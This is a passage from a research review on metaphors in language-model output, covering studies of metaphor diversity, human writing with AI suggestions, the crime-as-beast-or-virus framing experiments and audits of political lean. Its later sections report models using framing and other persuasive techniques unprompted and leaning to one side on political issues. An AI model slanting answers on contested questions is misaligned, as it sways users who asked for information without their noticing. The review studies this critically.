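Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, tested whether asking for metaphors from different cultures produces more variety. They used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and asked it for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom, each associated with the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no named culture. The instructions were to give culturally grounded answers and avoid "tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes". They ran each of the 30 combinations 20 times and collected 600 metaphors, all in English.

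For death in India, 17 of the 20 answers used the same image: a clay pot shatters, and the air inside merges with the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. If the other three answers all differed from it and from one another, the shares are 0.85 and three times 0.05, and the effective number of metaphors is

1 / (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²) = 1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4.

The twenty answers thus had about as much variety as one and a half distinct answers. (Schaeffer and colleagues use a different, entropy-based formula that gives rare answers more weight. It would give 1.8 here, and it gives 1.86 for the single-metaphor answers about time.) Most of the answers about death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old Chinese idiom. The answers about success in India, by contrast, used stepwells, hand-loomed textiles and training in raga, and no metaphor was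 much more common than the others.

The clay pot is a rather profound metaphor, and a single reader might learn something from it. The problem appears only across the whole pool of answers, where an image from one school of thought stands in for everything that people in India say about death. But Chang and colleagues did not ask any people the same question. An instruction to be culturally grounded also favours the best-known images, and Indian writers given the same instruction might have converged on a few images too.

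Chang and colleagues also tested whether the answers with no culture named leaned towards the United States. For each of the five concepts, they compared the distance between the centre of these answers and the American centre with the distance to each of the other four countries' centres, making 20 comparisons in total. These answers were significantly closer to the American ones in six comparisons and to another country's in two (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom). The other twelve showed no significant difference. The American lean was clearest for death, where the Indian and Chinese answers mostly used a single image each, so part of that result may reflect how unusual the clay pot and the leaf are. Overall, this is weak support for a general American default. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model in one language and used no human judges.

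### When people write with a model's help

Most metaphors written with AI help will reach readers through a person who accepted, changed or rejected a suggestion. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested how this affects the pool of metaphors. The study recruited 644 people online, of whom 318 were native English speakers and 326 were native speakers of 34 other languages. Each person wrote four metaphors, about a boring class, disgusting food, a terrible film or show, and a messy room, by completing "It feels like…" and then "This is because…".

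Dong and Yakura divided the writers into three groups. The first worked alone. The second received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, and could use, adapt or ignore them. The third wrote a metaphor first, then received five suggested explanations for it. The table shows how similar the metaphors, excluding their explanations, were on average to the centre of their pool, so a higher number means less diversity.

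| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Suggested metaphors reduced diversity in both groups. If diversity is defined as one minus similarity, it fell by about 6 per cent among native speakers and about 9 per cent among non-native speakers. Suggested explanations made no significant difference.

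Without AI, non-native speakers' pool of metaphors was more diverse than native speakers'. Dong and Yakura could not detect this gap when AI suggested metaphors, but their direct test of whether it had shrunk was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI ideas removed it. Among writers who had AI help, non-native speakers who worked with it in their own language had slightly more diverse pools than those who worked in English, but they had chosen the language themselves and may have differed in other ways.

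The result for suggested explanations offers limited reassurance. Those writers had finished their metaphors before the AI suggested anything, so their metaphors would be expected to stay diverse. When Dong and Yakura measured metaphor and explanation together, this pool was also less diverse than the one written without AI, and no more diverse than the one with suggested metaphors. They interpret this as AI making the style of expression more uniform without changing the ideas. But writers use the explanation to spell out the mapping, such as what the boring class and the waiting room have in common. If the explanations grew more alike in substance as well as in style, readers would be getting varied images with similar lessons. The vectors cannot be used to tell whether only the style changed or the substance did too.

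Dong and Yakura then replaced the human participants with simulated ones. They gave three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b) a description of each participant, including age, education, native language and politics, and had the models write as that person. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one written with AI-suggested metaphors. The most diverse simulated pool, from Claude, reached 75.3 per cent of the diversity of the human pool written without AI. Having the simulated non-native speakers write in their native languages and then translate helped, but did not close the gap. Raising the temperature did not close it either, and at the extreme about one word in seven of GPT-4o mini's output was gibberish.

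So a person choosing among AI suggestions lost far less variety than a model writing alone. The writers evidently did more than copy.

The suggestions narrowed the pool of metaphors as a whole, but they could still improve each writer's own. Another 351 people rated the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing whether AI had been involved. Suggested metaphors raised native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by almost 5 points, and raised scores for aptness and quality of explanation by 3 to 4 points for both native and non-native speakers. Non-native speakers had no measurable gain in novelty. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors, so the AI mostly helped people avoid bad ones.

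Dong and Yakura list several limits. They studied one short task, considered only one kind of human diversity, language background, and had people write independently, whereas teammates might inspire or imitate one another. They also measured everything in English, which may hide some differences, and future models may do better. The suggestions came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is well behind the models people use now.

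### Errors that do not cancel

If metaphors affect judgement, relying on a few of them can bias readers' average judgement more than using many. Suppose readers judge how urgently a government should cut its borrowing, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each metaphor pushes everyone who reads it about 10 points too high or too low, and the direction varies independently from one metaphor to the next. If everyone reads the same metaphor, the average judgement is off by about 10 points. If twenty metaphors are equally common, most of the pushes cancel out, and the average is typically off by 10 divided by the square root of 20, or about 2.2 points.

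In general, the variance of the average error is the variance for one metaphor multiplied by the sum of the squared shares, so the typical error is 10 divided by the square root of the effective number of metaphors. In the clay-pot case, where the effective number is 1.4, the typical error is about 8.5 points. The number of readers does not appear in the formula, because adding readers averages out their personal quirks but does not reduce a push that they all share.

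Asking a second chatbot also protects a reader less than it seems to. Parikh remarks that a person who consults three assistants draws three samples from nearly the same distribution. Someone who gets the household comparison from two chatbots may even take the second as confirmation of the first.

The argument is weak where it assumes that different metaphors err independently. A maxed-out credit card, a bar tab and a loan from the in-laws all make a deficit look careless, so their errors would add up despite the different wording. A single good metaphor also informs readers better than twenty worse ones would. When models keep using the same metaphor, it matters more whether that metaphor is good.

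### People have stock metaphors too

The river metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus, and a model that keeps writing it might be reflecting how people talk about time. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues compared the models with people on this request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

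Where researchers have compared models with people, the people have usually been more varied. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and compared them with the first answers that American students had given in an earlier study. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Oak made up 95 per cent of the models' trees and 31 per cent of the students'. In the 14 categories with full data on people, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with each model given one vote, and 8.9 for people. Countries were an exception, as two-thirds of the students named the United States and the models almost never did. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten models were more alike than stories people had written from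 the same prompts.

Trees and stories are not metaphors, so Dong and Yakura's experiment is the closest comparison. People did better than the models in it, but the experiment asked them to be creative and had them work alone, and in public life people do neither. For example, when the BBC's political editor said that the nation's credit card was maxed out, a large audience heard the same metaphor from one person. None of these studies compares chatbots with the mix of newspapers, broadcasters and politicians that people would otherwise have read or heard, so they can't show whether chatbots make public debate more uniform.

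These studies also all asked models to write metaphors as an exercise. Metaphors for time don't affect how people vote, and a model answering a question about public debt may use a metaphor without being asked for one. Such metaphors could be more or less varied than those in the exercises. The models repeated themselves even when told to avoid clichés, so the metaphors they use without being asked may be more conventional still. But real users phrase their questions in their own words and mention their own circumstances, and since each word a model writes depends on the text before it, their answers could vary more than answers to one fixed prompt. Variety also depends heavily on the topic. The most common idea appeared in 68 per cent of the answers about time and 23 per cent of those about nature, and only a count of metaphors in answers to political questions can show which of the two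 public debt resembles.

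## Whether a metaphor changes what people conclude

To test whether metaphors shift judgement, psychologists have mostly given two groups the same text with a different metaphor in each version. If the researchers assign readers to versions at random, a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the metaphor. All the experiments in this section used metaphors that people wrote.

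### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are about crime in an invented city called Addison. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If people reason about crime through the metaphor, calling crime a virus should make them think of causes and prevention, and calling it a beast should make them think of police and prisons.

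In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a six-sentence report. One version opened with "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and later had crime "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other opened with "Crime is a virus infecting the city of Addison" and had crime "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest was identical. In both versions, reported crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years, and murders from 330 to over 500.

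The students then wrote what they thought Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (better schools, a stronger economy). Enforcement made up 74 per cent of answers from students who read about a beast and 56 per cent from those who read about a virus.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran four more experiments online, with a slightly different report.

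| Experiment | Answers counted | Design | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | Metaphor appears twice | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | 246 | Only one word differs, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | 220 | Readers give a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a report with neither word | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | 178 | As in 2, but readers choose one of four topics to investigate | 40% | 22% |
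| 5 | 172 | As in 4, but the metaphor comes in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

The third experiment tested whether the word "beast" simply makes people think of hunting and cages. The word had no effect when it was not applied to crime. The fifth experiment tested timing. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end, just before the question, although it should have worked best there if it worked by being fresh in memory. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor changes how readers understand what follows. For example, the online report's statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened" could suggest a broken fence or a failing immune system.

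Unlike the others, the fourth experiment asked readers to choose what to find out about rather than what to do. A metaphor that affects which questions people ask could keep influencing them after they have forgotten it, because they would go on to collect evidence that suits it. The list of topics also affected the answers. Only about 30 per cent of readers in that experiment chose an enforcement topic, whereas 62 per cent had suggested enforcement in the second. The two experiments asked different questions, and that difference changed the answers more than the metaphor did.

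Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, then asked readers to choose the best solution from a list. The metaphor still affected their choices. In the versions with five solutions, two were reforms (education and the economy) and two were plainly enforcement (street patrols and longer prison sentences). The fifth was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes and do more community outreach, and the later dispute was largely about how to classify it.

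### Adding a report without a metaphor

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that opened with "Crime is a problem" so that they could compare the beast and virus metaphors with plain language, and not only with each other. They also suspected that the original report tested more than one word, because later phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" could be reinforcing the metaphor. So they wrote a second set of reports that replaced those phrases with literal ones.

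Steen and colleagues ran four experiments. The first was in Dutch, about the real city of Almere, and the other three were in English, about Addison. Readers ranked the same five solutions, and the researchers scored each reader from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two were enforcement. They counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done in 2013.

None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus". Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either.

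In the first two experiments, readers had also ranked the solutions before they saw the report. Their average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever word they had read. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement, with or without a metaphor. That is plausible, but the first ranking was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about Addison, where crime was rising fast. Some readers may have thought Addison needed more police than other places.

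The first three experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Each had about 250 people, and Steen and colleagues calculated that such a sample had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting one, so they ran a fourth. Judging by the fourth experiment's published averages, the beast metaphor could have raised enforcement scores by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) compared with the virus metaphor. That is much less than the original experiment found, but the estimate depends on counting neighbourhood watch as enforcement.

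### The reply

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, argue that people no longer saw neighbourhood watch as a form of enforcement. In 2011, 35 people rated it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, 242 people rated it at 37. Ratings of the other four solutions to crime hardly changed. People in 2014 also matched neighbourhood watch with the metaphor of crime as a virus more often than with crime as a beast.

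They then ran the five-solution experiment again with 526 people and combined the results with those of the 350 people in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who had read the original beast or virus report. As their first choice, 32 per cent of virus readers picked neighbourhood watch, compared with 20 per cent of beast readers. The table shows how much the result depends on the classification.

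| Neighbourhood watch counted as | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement (2011 ratings) | 54% | 61% |
| Reform (2014 ratings) | 34% | 30% |

The metaphors appear to have the opposite of the predicted effect under the old classification and the predicted effect under the new one, but the gap under the new one is only about 4 percentage points. In a direct comparison of the two percentages, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16 times in 100 if the metaphors had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a significant effect, but it comes from a statistical model that also included sex, age and politics, and that a program selected by trying many combinations of factors. The model allowed the metaphor's effect to differ between men and women, and the estimated effect is significant for women but almost exactly zero for men.

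The difference on neighbourhood watch itself is much harder to attribute to chance, and it is the best evidence in the reply that the metaphor had an effect. However, Thibodeau and Boroditsky noticed the pattern in Steen and colleagues' data before they collected the new ratings, so they were using the ratings to explain a result they had already seen. The option also includes "community outreach", and nobody knows which half appealed to readers who saw the virus metaphor.

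A second new experiment avoided the problem by offering only two solutions, street patrols and education. Among its 521 participants, 61.0 per cent of those who read the beast version chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read the virus version. A direct comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.08. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the metaphor made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a p-value of 0.039 and call the effect reliable, but they tested whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor the reader had seen. That can happen without any effect if patrols are popular and more people happen to read the beast version.

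Thibodeau and Boroditsky also object to the control, arguing that "problem" is a different word rather than a neutral one. When 248 people rated how severe each opening made crime seem, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, "virus" 78 and "beast" 80. "Horrific problem" scored 81, similar to the metaphors, but people found it a much more ordinary way to talk about crime. So if beast and problem readers give the same answers, that doesn't show that only the virus metaphor affected readers' answers.

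This is a good objection to using the control to explain how metaphors work, but a weaker one to using it for practical purposes. A writer deciding whether to call crime a beast usually has some plain wording as the alternative, and wants to know whether readers would answer differently.

The original claim about the size of the effect has held up least well. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that their metaphors shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by 8 points, and concluded that the metaphors mattered more than party did. In the two-solution experiment, the metaphors made a difference of about 8 points, while the gap between parties was 22 points, with 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols. They acknowledge that the metaphors had a smaller effect than party in this experiment, and add that real speakers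 can repeat and extend a metaphor, which their experiment did not do.

Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the first experiment with a translated report and 115 students and graduates. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, they describe the result as a successful replication. Readers of the beast version leaned more towards enforcement, but the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test (one that ignores differences in the unexpected direction), and only after they left out the 26 per cent of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they counted mixed answers as in the original experiment, the difference was not significant.

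Half the readers saw a simile, "crime is like a virus", in place of the metaphor. Overall, this made no difference to the answers. The beast and virus versions led to significantly different answers among people who read the metaphors but not among those who read the similes. However, each comparison involved only about forty people, too few to show that "like" weakens the effect.

Together, the crime experiments give reasonable evidence that one word can sometimes change what some readers conclude. They don't support treating 18 points as the typical effect. The larger and later samples are consistent with a shift of a few points or no shift at all.

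### Do readers notice?

In each of their 2011 experiments that used a metaphor, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked readers which part of the report had influenced them most. Only 3 per cent chose the metaphor in the first experiment, 7 per cent in the second, 15 per cent in the fourth and 10 per cent in the fifth. Most chose the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions of the report. The results did not change when the researchers removed the people who had named the metaphor, and they call its influence covert.

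That word could mean that readers did not notice the metaphor, or that they noticed it without realising it had influenced them. The question also asked only for the most influential part, so someone who felt that "beast" had mattered a little and the 500 murders a lot would correctly cite the murders.

The later experiments separate these possibilities better, because readers had to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a ___". Across three samples from 2014, 65 per cent gave the right word or a close synonym. Readers recalled "virus" (70 per cent) more often than "beast" (58 per cent). Most readers had therefore noticed the metaphor, at least enough to recall it a few moments later.

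Thibodeau and Boroditsky found, as they had in 2013, that people who had forgotten the metaphor were just as likely as those who remembered it to choose a solution that fitted it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the whole effect is only a few points, and even a sample of 1,123 people is too small to show reliably whether an effect of that size is larger in one subgroup than in another.

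Steen and colleagues cite research suggesting that metaphors persuade more when people actively recognise them as metaphors, so noticing a metaphor may not protect readers from its influence. The crime experiments show that readers rarely credit the metaphor with their decision, but none tested whether readers would decide differently if the metaphor were pointed out to them or if they were told where it might mislead.

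### Pooled estimates

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It pooled studies from 1983 to 2000 that compared metaphorical with literal messages, and found a correlation of 0.07 between reading the metaphor and changing one's attitude. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09. Both are small, since 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

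In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) pooled 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants. They included doctoral dissertations and conference papers because journals are less likely to publish experiments in which researchers find no effect. They required every experiment to have a version without a metaphor, so they left out the 2011 crime study but included the four experiments by Steen and colleagues.

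They report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose people rate a policy on a scale from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5. If readers of the literal text average 4.00 and readers of the metaphor average 4.06, then d is 0.06 / 1.5 = 0.04.

If opinions follow a bell curve and exactly half the readers of the literal text support the policy, a d of 0.04 would raise support from 50 to 51.6 per cent. It shifts the whole curve by 0.04 standard deviations, which moves some readers who were just below the dividing line over it. The table converts the other estimates in the same way, after changing the correlations into d.

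| Experiments pooled | d | Support rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Sopory and Dillard, attitudes | 0.14 | 55.6% |
| Later meta-analysis, 2001 to 2015 | 0.18 | 57.1% |
| Brugman and colleagues, all 91 | 0.11 | 54.4% |
| Metaphorical concepts (36 experiments) | 0.22 | 58.7% |
| Metaphorical wording (55 experiments) | 0.04 | 51.6% |
| Metaphorical wording, effect on attitudes | 0.03 | 51.2% |
| Metaphorical wording, effect on beliefs | 0.27 | 60.6% |

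On the same scale, the gap between 74 and 56 per cent in the first crime experiment equals a d of almost 0.5. That experiment compared two metaphors that push readers towards opposite conclusions, so its gap should be larger than the gap between one metaphor and plain language, but doubling 0.04 gives only 0.08.

In the 55 wording experiments, researchers put metaphorical expressions into a text, for example by describing the euro crisis with phrases such as "under fire" and "losing ground". In the 36 concept experiments, they presented the issue metaphorically, but the text did not have to contain any metaphors. For example, news coverage can treat an election as a game by concentrating on who is ahead in the polls. Readers of that coverage get different information from readers of an article about policies, and the information, rather than the metaphor, may change their minds. Brugman and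 colleagues did not set out to separate these two effects. The 0.04 from the wording experiments is therefore the better guide to the effect of a metaphor added to an otherwise similar text.

Even that figure may be too high. Effects were larger in journal articles (0.13) than in dissertations and other outlets (0.05), though this difference was only marginally significant. Effects also tended to be larger in smaller experiments. Both patterns would be expected if experiments that found no effect had gone unpublished. But one check produced an estimate of only one missing experiment, and another showed no sign that researchers had tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

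An average can also be close to zero because some metaphors work well while others do nothing or backfire. The results of the 91 experiments varied much more than chance would explain. Brugman and colleagues looked for reasons and found few. The effect of metaphorical wording did not depend on whether participants were students, where they lived or which political topic they read about.

Metaphorical wording changed beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, more than attitudes, such as support for a policy. A reader of the credit card metaphor could come to believe that the country is near its borrowing limit and still want the government to spend. But only 16 of the wording experiments measured beliefs, and the estimated effect on beliefs is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.48. The experiments found no reliable effect on what people intended to do.

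Small effects on individuals can still add up. If a metaphor raised support for a policy from 50 to 51.6 per cent among a million readers, 16,000 more people would support it, and Brugman and colleagues point out that a few votes can decide an election. The effect would have to last until the vote, however, and participants in the crime experiments answered within minutes, so those experiments don't show whether it would.

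### Household budgets, cancer and floods

Using survey data and an experiment on people in Britain, Barnes and Hicks found no evidence that comparing government finances to a household budget caused people to want a smaller deficit. They chose austerity as a case where metaphorical framing should work well, because the analogy is simple, nearly everyone has managed a budget, and few people know much about government finance. They conclude that people who already supported cuts used the analogy afterwards to justify their view.

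Surveys often ask people once whether they think of the national budget as a household's and whether they favour cuts. If people who say yes to the first also tend to say yes to the second, the metaphor may have persuaded them, or they may have adopted it because it suited them. Such a survey cannot show which happened. The experiment's null result is also limited, because British voters had been hearing about the nation's credit card for a decade. One more exposure might change nothing even if earlier ones had changed a good deal.

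It can be hard to predict which conclusion a metaphor favours. *The War on Prevention*, a 2015 paper by Hauser and Schwarz that Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite, reports in its subtitle that warlike metaphors for cancer "hurt (some) prevention intentions". One might expect the common description of cancer as an enemy to make people do more to avoid it. One possible reason it doesn't is that much of prevention is restraint, such as drinking less or staying out of the sun, which has no obvious counterpart in fighting a war.

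The virus metaphor in the crime experiments is similarly ambiguous. People talk of fighting infections as well as preventing them, and in the 2014 ratings they agreed less about which solutions fit the virus than about which fit the beast. A writer could also call crime a cancer that grows inside a community instead of an infection that passes between its members, and the two metaphors might suggest different treatments.

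The same source domain can support opposite positions on immigration. Christmann and Göhring mention the "refugee flood", a common phrase in Europe. In this mapping, the refugees are the water, the country is the land behind the dam, and a fence is the sensible response. But a speaker could also describe refugees as people whom a flood has driven from their homes. The water is then the war they fled, and the sensible response is to give them rescue and shelter. A researcher who only counted flood metaphors would put both speakers in the same group.

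One research team studied the first of these mappings in two ways. On Twitter, supporters of a wall on the US-Mexico border used flood metaphors more often than other people did. This evidence has the same weakness as the surveys on household budgets, since supporters may have chosen the metaphor because they already wanted a wall. In the team's experiment, people who read that illegal immigrants "flood into our nation and drown out the native population" supported the wall more than people who read that they "come into our nation and displace" it. The experiment is much better evidence of persuasion, but it doesn't test the flood metaphor alone, because drowning is also a more frightening idea than displacement.

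Counting likes and shares does not measure how persuasive a metaphor is. People share posts they already agree with, and sometimes posts that make them angry, so a metaphor can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. To measure persuasion, researchers need to know what similar people think when they haven't read the metaphor.

Much of the writing on political metaphor lacks such a comparison. In *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, Boeynaems and colleagues (2017) reviewed 109 studies. Some were critical discourse analyses, in which scholars interpret speeches and news reports, and others measured people's responses. The metaphors in the discourse studies were typically more negative and more extreme, and more often came from real texts. Defenders of strong effects can therefore fairly reply to the meta-analyses that experimenters have mostly tested mild metaphors.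 However, the discourse studies did not measure what audiences concluded.

### When effects are more likely

Metaphorical wording may have so little effect in politics partly because the metaphors are familiar. Brugman and colleagues suggest that many political metaphors are already part of how people think about the subject. If so, readers of the literal text may be using the metaphor too, and the experiment compares two groups who think in the same way. A new metaphor could give readers a way of reasoning they did not already have. This fits Bowdle and Gentner's proposal that people understand a novel metaphor by actively comparing the two things it links. It is also consistent with the crime experiments, where people rated "beast" and "virus" as fairly unusual descriptions of crime (33 and 40 out of 100 for conventionality). But those experiments did not vary novelty, so they can't show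 that it made the difference.

Readers' prior opinions have a clearer effect than the metaphor. In Steen and colleagues' first two experiments, the solution readers preferred before they saw the report strongly predicted the one they preferred afterwards, and the metaphor did not predict it. In the 2011 study, 63 per cent of the answers from Democrats and independents fitted the metaphor they had read, compared with 49 per cent of those from Republicans, who already leaned more towards enforcement. Metaphors probably have the most influence on readers who have not yet made up their minds. Steen and colleagues add that people may not need a metaphor to understand an easy topic like crime, and that a more difficult topic might give different results.

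A longer text could strengthen or weaken a metaphor's effect. An early metaphor can influence how people read more sentences, and the writer can return to it several times, but it also competes with more facts. The crime reports were only about 70 words long, and at that length, extra phrases that supported the metaphor had no measurable additional effect. Position had a clearer effect. The metaphor influenced readers' conclusions when it appeared in the first sentence but not when it appeared in the last, although each of those results comes from fewer than 200 people.

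Finally, nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read only one metaphor. A reader who meets both the beast and the virus may notice that each leaves something out. When participants saw several frames or answered questions repeatedly, Brugman and colleagues used only the first frame or the first set of answers, so their averages also describe people who have not yet met a competing view. During an election campaign, voters are likely to hear the other side's metaphor within a day or two. Someone who asks a chatbot about public debt and reads only its household comparison is in much the same position as the people in the experiments.

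## Which metaphors models bring to contested questions

Someone who asks a chatbot whether the government should borrow more is asking for information or advice, not a metaphor. The premise that models bring metaphors to contested questions unasked is true only if metaphors appear in their answers to ordinary questions like this one.

### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), an audit of five language models, is the closest thing to a survey of such answers. The title refers to a model's use of persuasive techniques when nobody asked it to persuade. The researchers took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on politics, mental health, marketing and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking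 for facts, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3 answered. Each model was tested with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 conditions).

When models were not instructed to persuade, they used at least one of 40 listed techniques in all but three of 7,657 turns. Logical appeal was the most common, at 68.9 per cent of turns, and framing came second, at 34.3 per cent. Framing appeared in about 5 per cent of 372 upvoted comments that people had left under the same Reddit posts, 29.4 points less than in the model turns. When the models were instructed to persuade, framing rose by 18.4 points, to just over half of turns.

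"Framing" on this list is much wider than metaphor. In one example from the marking instructions, a smoker is told that "the good news" is that quitting can greatly reduce the risk. This counts as framing because it puts the situation in a positive light, though it contains no comparison. Another example describes nicotine patches with a simile, "It's like giving your brain a safer, slower way to adjust", but is classed as logical appeal. So the 34.3 per cent includes answers without a metaphor and omits some answers with one.

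The marking was also imprecise. Two experts first marked 53 model responses independently. Their agreement on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 across all decisions but only 0.60 when each technique counted equally, so they must have disagreed often about some of the less common techniques. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models in the audit, then marked everything else. Its precision against the experts was 58 per cent, which suggests that neither expert had given about four in ten of its labels. By a looser measure, it did much better on model responses (98 per cent) than on Reddit comments (73 per cent), which could account for some of the gap between models and people. Model replies also tend to be long, which leaves more room for any technique.

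These problems probably don't entirely explain a gap as large as 29 points, so it is good evidence that models slant what they say more often than Reddit commenters do, at least with simulated users. But Poungpeth and colleagues did not separate metaphors from other kinds of framing, and they caution that a message that uses a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

### Counting the metaphors

In *A Comparative Analysis of Metaphorical Cognition in ChatGPT and Human Minds*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted the metaphors in answers that people and an early version of ChatGPT had given to the same questions. They used MetaPro, a program that identifies metaphorical words and the concepts they connect. The figures below are their totals divided by the number of questions.

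| Subject | Questions | Metaphors per question, people | Metaphors per question, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,218 | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Finance | 3,925 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Computer science | 796 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Medicine | 1,119 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

ChatGPT produced more metaphors than people did on finance, the closest of these subjects to public debt. But these are counts, not rates per word. Writing longer answers, or more answers to each question, would raise either side's count even if its style were plainer.

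MetaPro's accuracy is hard to assess too. Three psychology students checked 200 sentences, judged 219 of its 263 mappings correct, and found 21 metaphors it had missed. MetaPro had found at least one metaphor in every sentence they checked, so the check can't measure how often it misses a sentence's only metaphor.

The mappings are very abstract. MetaPro labels "she devoured his novels" as treating pleasure as a bodily process, and "activity is action" and "property is act" were among the most common mappings in ChatGPT's answers. Labels like these could not distinguish public debt as a household's debt from public debt as a farmer's loan. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT's answers about money contained many metaphors, but not which way any of them would sway a reader.

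People who read closely can say more about each metaphor, but they cover much less text. In *An Ethical and Rhetorical Framework to Analyze LLM-generated Texts*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2026) studied essays that ChatGPT wrote in April 2025. The prompt asked for about 3,000 characters supporting a clear opinion on either robots that care for elderly people or productivity in a four-day working week. Two of the researchers read ten of the 62 essays together and marked the figures of speech. They found only 11 metaphors and 10 personifications, compared with 57 enumerations, 49 antitheses (contrasts between opposites) and 45 climaxes (series that build in force).

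Eleven metaphors in ten essays looks very low beside the corpus of ordinary English in which annotators marked about 13 per cent of words as metaphorical. At that rate, a 3,000-character essay of about 500 words would contain about 65 metaphorical words. Raffini and colleagues probably counted only metaphors that a trained reader would notice, while the corpus annotators also marked everyday ones, such as "attack" in "attack an argument". Anyone who reports how many metaphors a model uses needs to say which kind of count they made. The study also had no human essays for comparison, and its prompt asked for an opinion, so the essays show how ChatGPT argues on request rather than how it presents information.

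### A lean in claims and a lean in images

There is much more evidence about which side models take. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 3,916 ways real users ask for writing, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of these prompts. They used one of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, to rate every response on a five-point scale from only positive about the issue to only negative, with neutral or ambivalent in the middle.

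With neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini gave the same kind of response at least half the time on 180 of the 212 issues. That response was neutral on 69 of them and favourable or unfavourable on the other 111. They include issues such as domestic violence, on which few people would want balance. The eight models leaned in very similar ways, and on the 20 issues where the researchers could compare them with American voters, all eight were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

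This scale measures stance, meaning which good or bad points about an issue a text presents. A text can be balanced in stance but one-sided in its metaphor. Suppose a model writes, "Some economists want the government to borrow less, and others want it to invest more. They disagree about how much the nation can still put on its card." The first sentence gives each camp equal space. The second presents the dispute as being about how close the country is to a limit, which is how the first camp sees it. If the second sentence were "They disagree about which fields are worth draining", it would present the dispute as being about which investments pay, which is how the second camp sees it. A stance classifier would probably mark both versions as neutral.

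A metaphor that compares a government to a household can liken public debt to a mortgage or to a credit card balance, which imply different things about borrowing. A researcher looking for a political lean in metaphors would therefore have to record the mapping and what it implies, as well as the source domain.

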